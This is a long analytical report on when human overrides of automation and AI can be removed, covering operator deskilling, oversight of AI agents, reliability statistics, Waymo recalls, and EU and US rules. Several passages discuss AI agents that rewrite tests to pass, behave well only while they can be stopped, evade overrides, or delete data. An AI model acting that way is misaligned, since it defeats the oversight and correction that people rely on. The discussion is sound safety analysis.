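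An operator who keeps their skills may still not know what the plant is doing. In manually run plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over within seconds has no time to do that. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large to offset.

Misplaced trust can also stop a skilled and well-informed person from checking at all. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging whether those decisions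 are right.

### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 US airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers turned off different parts of the automation and counted the pilots' significant errors.

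The pilots could still steer fairly well when they flew the arrival without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows how to steer. They strayed from their assigned course once in 48 chances and from their assigned altitude five times, compared with no course errors and one altitude error on autopilot. Only two said they ever practised flying without these aids.

They did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they used older radio navigation instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. All 16 had learned this method thoroughly in training, but none still practised it.

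The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. Pilots said aloud that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but many did not solve the problem in time. Twelve followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight of them did so at least four times.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following along while the computer navigated, and so lost the skill. The correlations would look the same if some pilots were less attentive with or without automation.

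Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. It may also overstate the danger, because the researchers told the copilot not to mention problems that a real copilot would point out. But a 1971 experiment tested pilots before and after four months without flying and found the same pattern, with pilots keeping their hand-eye skills and forgetting procedures.

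### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months or so afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

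The study is observational, and the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The patients in that period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

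The results from the days with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. In a randomised trial, the same system had increased detection by about a fifth. An increase of that size would bring the second period's rate without AI from 22.4% to about 27%, close to what the doctors achieved with it, but would bring the earlier rate to 34%. The patients in the second period may therefore have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour another explanation, that doctors who use AI get worse without it, so trials that compare the two exaggerate the AI's benefit.

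*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed, though a fall to about 23% is within the margin of uncertainty. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference was not significant after adjustment, and they had gained more than a year of experience in the meantime.

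The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors could still do the job but were less attentive because of misplaced trust, which is easier to reverse than lost skill. But automation usually fails while people are still relying on it, so the Polish study is closer to the conditions in which someone needs an override.

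### Checking an AI agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They could read its steps and correct it, but ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant who was ordering food believed a log that listed three items in the shopping cart when the cart held only two.

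The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. All three figures are rough because the study had only 12 participants. Even so, a company that judged the display by speed and user confidence would have considered it a success.

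In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily identified the fault when the code visibly failed its checks, but often missed it and remained confident when the checks passed. Some ran generic tests that could not have exposed the fault, and others found evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews, one user said that finding an invented citation "snapped me out of it". People will get fewer such reminders as agents improve.

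Both studies measured how well people supervise an agent but not whether they had become worse at it. The tasks were also artificial, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies as a weakness of most experiments in this field.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) is an observational study of a person working with a team of AI agents on real scientific work. Across three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These shares are low, but the person checked whether the results made physical sense, while the agents mostly looked for problems in code and logs. In one case, the person noticed that measurements were still 0.05 millimetres apart although the settings allowed 0.01, and an agent then fixed the underlying code.

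### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at gathering evidence, weighing alternatives and doubting a plausible answer, all of which good oversight requires. Someone who learns a job with an agent from the start may never acquire these skills.

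They also describe how the damage could spread to the agent. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of what the systems do. A tired overseer is likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the company counts that approval as a success, training will favour such summaries, and the next overseer will find it harder to see what the agent did.

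This loop is plausible, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility. Their evidence for lost skill comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from people's own accounts. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and compare them with people who kept doing the work themselves. Any loss may come from giving up the work rather than from overseeing it, so a programmer who reviews an agent's code four days a week and writes her own on the fifth might keep her skills.

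Two of the proposed remedies match Ghanem's conditions for competent review. People would form their own view before seeing the agent's, and would regularly practise without the agent. The software could also group related actions for people to review together. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and reward careful checking instead of output. The person who approves an action should not profit from it.

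Mitchell and colleagues would also plant known errors, which they call canaries. Anyone who missed them would get a rest or retraining, whereas Yin and colleagues proposed using planted errors to set pay. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. An employer could reduce that risk by revealing each planted error immediately afterwards, so that people can still see how reliable the system is. An employer could also use canaries to estimate how well the override works, which is otherwise hard to know when real failures are rare, but the estimate would be rough. If someone caught 20 of 40 planted errors, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

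Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. Users may also dislike features that make them think harder. Another objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user has to keep up. This explains why adapting to agents may be harder, but not why people would fail to do it.

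### When the override protects no one

If people have become poor at the task, an override may only appear to offer protection. The company pays for it, customers assume somebody is in control, and engineers may put off building an automatic safeguard because a person is supposed to step in. A confused operator can also make a fault worse. Bainbridge accepted part of this argument. She wrote that where a failure unfolds within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not exist.

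But poor performance may reflect a lack of practice more than a lack of ability. A lower success rate raises the break-even failure rate, so a company that cuts training and then tests its staff will find the override poor value. If it then removes the control, the remaining skilled staff will lose their reason to stay in practice. To find out what the override could be worth, the company would have to test people after a refresher course and count the course as part of the override's cost.

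Whether people can still use an override also depends on the type of control. The pilots in Casner's study almost always noticed a fault but often failed to deal with it. In a plant where stopping is safe, someone who can only notice a fault may still be able to use a stop control safely long after losing the skill to take over. Pilots can't stop an aircraft in flight, so they still need that skill.

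### What practice costs and what it achieves

Practice can restore an override's value, but it becomes harder to justify as the automation improves. At the plant with the $50 million accident, raising the operator's chance of success by ten percentage points is worth $50,000 a year if the automation fails once in 100 years, but only $5,000 a year if it fails once in 1,000 years. Operators also learn less from real faults, so the company has to pay for more practice to maintain their skills. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, but in the break-even model, a company has the least reason to pay for training when its automation is most reliable. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes a similar problem in armed forces, where soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks they may never perform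 for real in their careers.

Drills did not clearly help the airline pilots in Casner's study. Seven of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the three instrument failures. This may be because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which do not prepare pilots for others. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies through simulated events that the trainee does not expect.

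Pilots also practised the wrong things in normal flight. Eleven of the 16 sometimes flew with the autopilot off but left on the flight director, which calculates and displays how to steer. None practised navigating without the flight computer, a task they did badly in the test.

One extra four-hour simulator session a year would cost $4,000 per crew if the simulator, an instructor and two pilots cost $1,000 an hour in total, which is an invented figure. Casner's pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, so the session would add about $6 to the cost of each flight hour. The full cost may be much higher if the airline has to take crews off the schedule. The discount that Boeing promised Southwest suggests that both companies expected simulator training to be expensive.

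Casner and colleagues point to evidence that computer-based simulators, which are cheaper than full cockpit simulators, can maintain reasoning skills, the skills the pilots in their study most needed to practise. Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. This has little downside where a small mistake does no harm, and some operators may welcome it. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched it to manual.

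## When is a good record enough to remove an override?

A company that wants to drop an override usually points to how long its automation has worked without trouble. A simple statistical rule is that a system with no failures in n trials probably has a failure rate below 3/n. If the rate were exactly 3/n, the chance of getting through all n trials without a failure would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%, and a less reliable system would have an even smaller chance.

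At the plant with the $50 million accident, the override costs more than it saves if the automation fails less than 0.004 times a year. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3/0.004 = 750 years of operation without a failure, or about 1,190 years with one failure. Many good systems would not pass the 750-year test, because even a system that averages one failure every 500 years, half the break-even rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in that time.

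The plant could accept a lower standard of proof. After 250 failure-free years, someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect 0.004 failures a year, so removing the override would break even on average. But the true rate would still have a 37% chance of being higher.

### Fleets and other evidence

One plant cannot run for 750 years to build a record, but 100 identical plants accumulate 750 plant-years in seven and a half years. Fleets of cars build up evidence even faster. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) starts from a US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. A driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe.

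Evidence from outside the road test can reduce that distance. If engineers could justify 90% confidence beforehand that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles would be enough. They might get such confidence from a simple, thoroughly checked backup that brings the car to a safe stop. With 10% confidence, they would need 476 million miles. This is more than the standard test requires, because the method uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with the engineers' stated beliefs.

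Less serious accidents are more common, so their rate can be measured sooner. Waymo reports that in 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The figures are weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer and may have different causes.

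### The limits of testing

A failure rate of 0.004 a year is a modest target compared with the one for critical equipment on airliners, which must typically have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed why testing cannot establish a rate that low. Someone who has watched a program run without failing, and has no other evidence, should give it even odds of running as long again without a failure. To give it even odds of lasting another billion hours, they would first have to watch it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

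Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

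Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can run far longer tests in simulation. But in a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that doubts about the test itself then matter more, such as whether it correctly recognises a failure. They also reject a single numerical limit for all software, since programs range from a few lines of code to air traffic control systems.

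Another solution is to avoid needing such a reliable program. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants in the early 1990s, designers could not assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed better protection, a separate system had to provide it.

### New conditions and new versions

A record collected with an override in place can make the automation look better than it is. If the plant's automation fails 0.008 times a year and operators catch half of the failures, the plant has 0.004 accidents a year. A manager who counted only accidents would conclude that the automation had reached the break-even rate, when it was failing twice as often. The count has to include every failure that operators corrected.

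Not every human takeover prevents an accident, and drivers may take over less often simply because they trust the car more. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on a falling number of takeovers.

The system may also meet conditions the record does not cover. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars built their record only on urban roads the company had already mapped. The same software might do worse on a snowy country road, and 270 million city miles are little help in estimating how much worse.

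An update creates a similar problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that test results support a claim about reliability only if they come from the same version of the software. A fix can add a fault worse than the one it removes, and according to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. If 100 plants update their software every month, each version runs for only about eight plant-years. The 3/n rule then puts the upper limit at 0.36 failures a year, 90 times the break-even rate.

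Starting from zero after every small change would be excessive. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence engineers may keep. If a car has driven the 69 million miles and then gets new software, engineers who are 99% confident that the new version is no worse need about 19 million more miles without a death. If they are only 80% confident, they need about 170 million. A company that updates often therefore needs good evidence of what each update changed.

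Fagan suggests that the directors of his tax-advice company might meet their duty to monitor the software just by making sure it has been updated to reflect the latest law. But the old record is least reliable just after an update, so that is when the directors should check most carefully.

A fix can also do less than a company expects. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

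### One flaw in every copy

Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but cars in a fleet run the same software and can all share a flaw. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), all 3,871 Waymo cars capable of driverless freeway travel had a flaw that could send them into construction zones at speed. Five incidents occurred in Phoenix on April 19, 2026. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction.

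Waymo updated every affected car in June. In November, three of its cars entered another construction closure near San Francisco, and California banned the company from the state's freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere and filed another recall for closed lanes before it had a remedy ready. It reported no collisions or injuries from these freeway incidents.

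A shared flaw is especially hard to detect if one event, such as a date the software cannot handle, can trigger it everywhere at once. Imagine 1,000 machines that each fail once in 1,000 years on average. If they fail independently, the fleet has about 30 failures in 30 years, and engineers can learn from the first. If they all fail together, there is a 97% chance that nothing happens in those 30 years. The fleet has then run for 30,000 machine-years, but that counts as only 30 years of evidence about this kind of failure. By the 3/n rule, that is too little to rule out a failure of the whole fleet once a decade.

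The override may also lack the capacity for such an event. Ten remote operators can help ten stranded cars at once, but not 1,000. A company that multiplies the harm from one failure by the average number of failures will miss this, because failures that happen together can make each other worse. For example, one stranded car may block an ambulance that is needed because of another.

### Random faults and wrong goals

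A worn sensor can fail on any day, so a record of ordinary operation gives a fair estimate of how often sensors fail. Once a long record shows that these failures are rare enough, an override that guards against them has lost most of its value.

An AI system can also do harm without malfunctioning, if its training gave it the wrong goal. Suppose a company wants a coding agent to write programs that work, but the agent has learned to write ones that pass their tests. On ordinary tasks, both goals produce the same code. The two goals conflict when the agent finds it could pass by changing the tests.

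Ordinary tasks provide almost no evidence about which goal the agent has. If both goals lead to the same behaviour in ordinary work, engineers who thought there was a 10% chance of the wrong goal should still think so after a million successful tasks. If the wrong goal instead caused visible misbehaviour in one ordinary task in 1,000, then 3,000 clean tasks would reduce their estimate to about 0.5%.

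The same calculation applies to the plant. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its AI controller has a wrong goal, and that a situation where this would cause the accident arises once every 20 years. The expected failure rate is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, which is above break-even, and good work in other situations does not lower it.

Waymo's freeway recall involved a mild version of this problem. In some cases the software recognised other hazards but put too much weight on avoiding them compared with staying out of the construction zone. Such a mistake may make no difference for millions of miles, until a car has to choose between the two dangers.

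A more capable system might also recognise whether anyone could stop it, and behave well only while someone could. Its record under supervision would then be no evidence of what it would do once the company removed the override. This may be unlikely for any particular system, but good behaviour under supervision cannot rule it out.

Engineers can stage unusual situations instead of waiting for them, which helps as long as the system behaves the same way in a test as it would in the real situation. The benefits of an override that guards against wrong goals do not always outweigh its drawbacks. The override helps only if a person notices that something is wrong, and an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may appear to be doing good work. It must also still work if the agent tries to get around it.

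### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI can replace a person whose main job is to catch routine mistakes, even if it misses many of the same mistakes as the first AI. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions. A second reviewer with independent errors would miss 10% of those, so 1% would get past both. If the second had similar training and missed 80% of what the first missed, 8% would get past both. But the paid testers in Anthropic's study missed about 95% of what the AI reviewer missed, so if people like them were the second reviewers, 9.5% would get past both.

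Software engineers have long had separate teams write the same program so that their errors would be independent. Experiments found that this made systems more reliable, but much less so than independent failures would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the teams sometimes make similar mistakes and that their programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, as in Ghanem's covariance term. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also found clear evidence of some improvement over a single version.

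A company can make its AI reviewer more independent by buying it from another developer, giving it different information than the agent gets, or adding fixed rules that involve no AI. Showing that this has worked is harder. To show that a second reviewer misses less than 1% of what the first one misses, engineers need 300 dangerous actions that the first reviewer missed and the second one caught. If the first misses one in ten, they need about 3,000 dangerous actions in total, and would probably have to stage them.

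An AI reviewer may have the same wrong goal as the agent it checks. If both learned from the same flawed measure of success, the reviewer could approve an action that people would reject. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is useful because it gives the agent information about what the human wants. A second AI can only predict that decision, so it is a better replacement for a person who looks for mistakes than for one who decides what the system is for.

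### The case for removal

Besides saving money, one reason to remove people is that a person can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. On January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that nobody crashed.

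As in the off-switch game, a person who keeps making mistakes at the same rate can end up doing net harm as the automation improves.

Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that the law should sometimes require automation and even prohibit human intervention. In her view, critics judge AI by its failures alone, when they should compare it with people on accuracy, consistency, openness to explanation and the ability to learn from mistakes. She thinks people overrate their own performance and prefer whatever they are used to. She also wants to keep safety separate from the question of jobs, which deserves its own policies. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that policymakers fall into a related trap when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process.

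Waiting for proof can also lead to deaths. If driverless cars were ten times safer than people, then at the death rate used by Zhao and colleagues, every billion miles that people drove while regulators waited for 95% confidence would lead to about ten avoidable deaths. Those deaths would not appear in the driverless cars' record because they would happen in crashes involving human drivers.

Some of Lobel's evidence is weaker than this argument. She cites a government figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but it leaves out the crashes that drivers prevent. She also says that a rule requiring autopilot on aircraft flying only 1,000 feet above or below one another takes humans out of the loop. But the pilots are still in the cockpit and can disconnect the autopilot, so they are on the loop. The rule lets the machine act by default, which is a smaller step than removing the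 means to stop it.

Her argument is strongest against laws that require a person to take part in every decision or sit in every vehicle. She supports the California governor's vetoes of two bills that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks, partly because a trucker's override might make the roads less safe. A bored operator who grabs the wheel could well cause an accident, but a button that only brings the truck to a controlled stop at the roadside carries less of that risk.

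### When removal is justified

The evidence supports removing an override if five conditions hold:

1. The system has run long enough, in the conditions it will face, to show that failures are rarer than the break-even rate. Failures that people corrected count as failures.
2. The evidence applies to the current version of the software.
3. A shared flaw cannot cause more failures at once than the remaining safeguards can handle.
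4. The main danger comes from faults that would appear in ordinary use, and not from wrong goals.
5. Any check that replaces the person catches failures that the system misses.

Two-pilot jets largely met the first condition by 1981, after millions of flights without a flight engineer. Waymo's decision to run cars without a human driver is harder to judge.

Waymo's record on city streets is strong, and its cars had nobody at the wheel to correct the software's mistakes. The comparison is only with human drivers, though, and software supervised by a person might do better than either. Suppose a supervisor in every car could have prevented half of the 185 injury crashes. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour and supervisors earned $25 an hour (both figures are invented), the supervisors would have cost $450 million, or about $5 million for each crash prevented, including minor ones. That money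 could probably prevent more injuries elsewhere, so removing the driver looks justified.

The freeway record does not meet the second or third condition. The June update did not keep the cars out of construction zones, and every car had the same flaw. Some of the incidents arose from wrong priorities, so the fourth condition is doubtful too. The remote assistants are part of what replaced the driver, and in Austin the assistant's answer made things worse. Even so, Waymo's June remedy included more remote assistance for cars that enter construction zones, so the company evidently still thinks people can help there.

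Waymo can keep a human override without putting a driver back in every car, because people can also restrict the whole fleet, as Waymo's safety committee did in May and California did in November. That override needs no equipment in the cars and costs nothing until someone uses it, so it would be worth keeping even if failures became extremely rare.

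## Which rules have kept overrides in place?

The burden of proof can force a company to keep an override despite good evidence against it, or let the company remove one without any evidence. Suppose a group of identical plants has run for 250 plant-years with one failure. The true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0002 to 0.019 per plant-year. That range includes the break-even rate of 0.004, so neither the company nor the regulator can prove whether the override is worth keeping. The override stays if the company has to prove that it isn't, but the company can remove it if the regulator has to prove that it is.

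Rules also differ in whether they bind every competitor, which matters wherever a firm gains business by being the first to drop a control. Some rules require the control itself, such as a pedal, which an inspector can easily check for. Others require only a result, such as a stopping distance, which lets companies find cheaper ways to comply but is harder to verify. Only some rules require anyone to test the control, or the people who would use it, once the system is in service.

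| | Who must prove removal is safe | Who is bound | What the rule requires | Tested in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two pilots on European jet airliners** | Manufacturers that want one pilot in the cruise | Every airline | A second person | Yes, in regular simulator checks |
| **Brake pedals in US cars** | A company seeking an exemption | Every carmaker | A pedal now, only braking performance as proposed | No, carmakers certify the design |
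| **Checks on US brokers' orders (Rule 15c3-5)** | A broker seeking an exemption | Every broker with market access | Effective checks of the broker's choice | Yes, in a yearly review |
| **Manual shutdown of US reactors (Part 53)** | The company seeking a licence | Every plant licensed under Part 53 | A way for operators to shut the reactor down | Yes, operators train and take examinations |

A "yes" in the last column can mean very little. In Knight Capital's review, nobody looked for missing controls.

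### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a general requirement for human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

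- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The first three abilities concern what the overseer knows, and the last two concern what the overseer can do. Sterz and colleagues named both as conditions for effective oversight. Another article of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but no law can ensure that they will care enough to use the button.

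The list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a stop button is not always required. That flexibility makes sense for software that ranks job applicants, where halting the program matters less than being able to reverse a rejection. It also lets a provider argue that a costly control would be disproportionate.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match can do great harm in those settings.

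In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in which a stand-alone AI system can count as high-risk. AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices, can also count. Classification depends largely on the provider's intended use. Article 14 therefore probably doesn't cover a coding agent sold for general programming, but it would probably cover an agent sold to screen job applicants. The law would not have required a stop button for the agents that deleted a Gmail inbox and a production database.

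No company had to comply with Article 14 in December 2026. The high-risk rules were due to take effect that August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline, it may keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final date for complying, August 2, 2030. A company whose product lacks a good stop control therefore has a reason to release it before the deadline and then leave the design alone. Most AI companies update their products too often to do this for long, but much will depend on which updates count as significant.

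### Emergency stops and driverless machines

EU law has required emergency stops on most machinery since the 1990s. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which replaces the existing machinery directive from January 20, 2027, keeps the requirement. A machine needs at least one emergency stop that people can see clearly and reach quickly. The stop must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks, and it must work in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Manufacturers may not substitute an emergency stop for guards and other protection.

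Portable machines that a person holds or guides by hand are exempt from the emergency stop requirement. So are machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, either because it would not stop the machine any faster or because the danger calls for a different response.

A manufacturer cannot leave out the button on the grounds that its machine almost never fails. In the break-even model, the second exception depends on s, the chance that the control helps, not on p, the rate of failures. Better automation lowers p, which does not weaken the requirement. The requirement may waste some money on very reliable machines, but a button costs little, and it is much easier to check whether a button would stop the blade than to check a manufacturer's estimate of p.

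The old directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a moving machine. The new regulation also covers mobile machines that work without one, such as driverless forklifts and farm robots. HMS Networks, which sells communication equipment for such machines, says they must let a supervisor receive information remotely where relevant. According to Computer & Automation's *Forced to act*, the supervisor must also be able to stop and restart the machine safely or move it to a safe position.

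The regulation limits remote control to these actions, and only while the supervisor can see the machine and its surroundings, directly or on a screen. The supervisor has a stop control and a very limited takeover control, and needs far less skill than a remote driver. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangers that require action, so that the supervisor doesn't have to spot them while watching a screen where almost nothing happens.

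The machine must not run unless its supervisory function is active, so an owner gains nothing by switching the function off to save money. However, a lost connection can idle a machine that was working safely. The regulation also does not limit how many machines one person may supervise, so an owner can still cut costs by assigning more machines to each supervisor. If a fault then stopped fifty forklifts at once, one person would have to deal with them all.

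The 2026 amendments moved most of the AI Act's requirements for machinery into the machinery regulation. The European Commission has to add them by August 2, 2028, with a level of protection consistent with the Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The rules on emergency stops and remote supervision can apply before these additions are made.

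### Two people on a freight train

US trains had about five crew members in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The engineer drives, while the conductor leads the crew, talks to dispatchers and deals with unusual situations such as mechanical faults. Since June 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, has required two crew members on most trains. Railroads and their trade associations challenged the rule, but a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one in August 2026. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling, *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), sets out the rule and the evidence on both sides.

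The rule leaves two ways to run a train with one person. Small and regional railroads only have to notify the FRA and meet certain safety requirements if they carry no hazardous materials or have already run the same kind of one-person operation for at least two years. One requirement is an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then brakes the train if the engineer stops responding. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval, as does any railroad that wants to start moving hazardous materials with one person. They must submit a risk assessment and show that the operation would be "as safe or safer" than with two people. If the FRA approves, they must report safety data every year.

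Two years of operation is a short record. By the 3/n rule, two years without a serious accident shows with 95% confidence only that a railroad averages fewer than 1.5 a year. The FRA accepted this record partly because it was adding the alerters and planned to watch these railroads closely.

Among other objections, the railroads claimed that the rule would make labour costs surge, as Chiem (2024) reports in *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule*. The largest railroads already ran their main lines with at least two people, so the rule could stop them from reducing their wage bill but would not raise it. The railroads called these lost savings the rule's largest cost. The FRA left them out of its estimate, which put the total cost at only $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for the paperwork and equipment needed to run one-person crews.

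The court accepted this because a railroad can still save the wages if it gets approval. But the savings are lost if the FRA rejects nearly every application. The railroads said the standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", but offered the court no evidence for this. The dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, pointed out that the FRA had counted the cost of blocked one-person operations when it proposed a similar rule in 2016.

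The rule looks almost free when wages are left out, but it could be worthwhile even with them included. If it preserved 1,000 conductors' jobs at $120,000 a year each (both figures are invented), the wages would total $120 million a year. In July 2013 a runaway oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. At about $13 million per life, close to the value US transport regulators use, preventing one such accident every five years would cover the wages, but nobody knows whether a second crew member would prevent even one.

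Unions argued that conductors do things that neither the engineer nor the automation can. A former engineer told the FRA about a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child, who survived. Others described conductors helping a sick colleague or opening a crossing so an ambulance could get through. A firefighters' union worried that a lone engineer might not tell emergency crews what the train was carrying.

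The FRA also relied on research into how engineers and conductors share mental work. It listed eight safety functions of a conductor that Positive Train Control, an automatic system for preventing collisions and speeding, does not perform, and noted that the system sometimes fails. Freight trains had also grown longer, some to nearly three miles.

The FRA's accident statistics are less convincing. The rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022, but the FRA did not connect the increase to crew size. Most trains had at least two people on board during that period, so accidents can become more common even with a conductor present.

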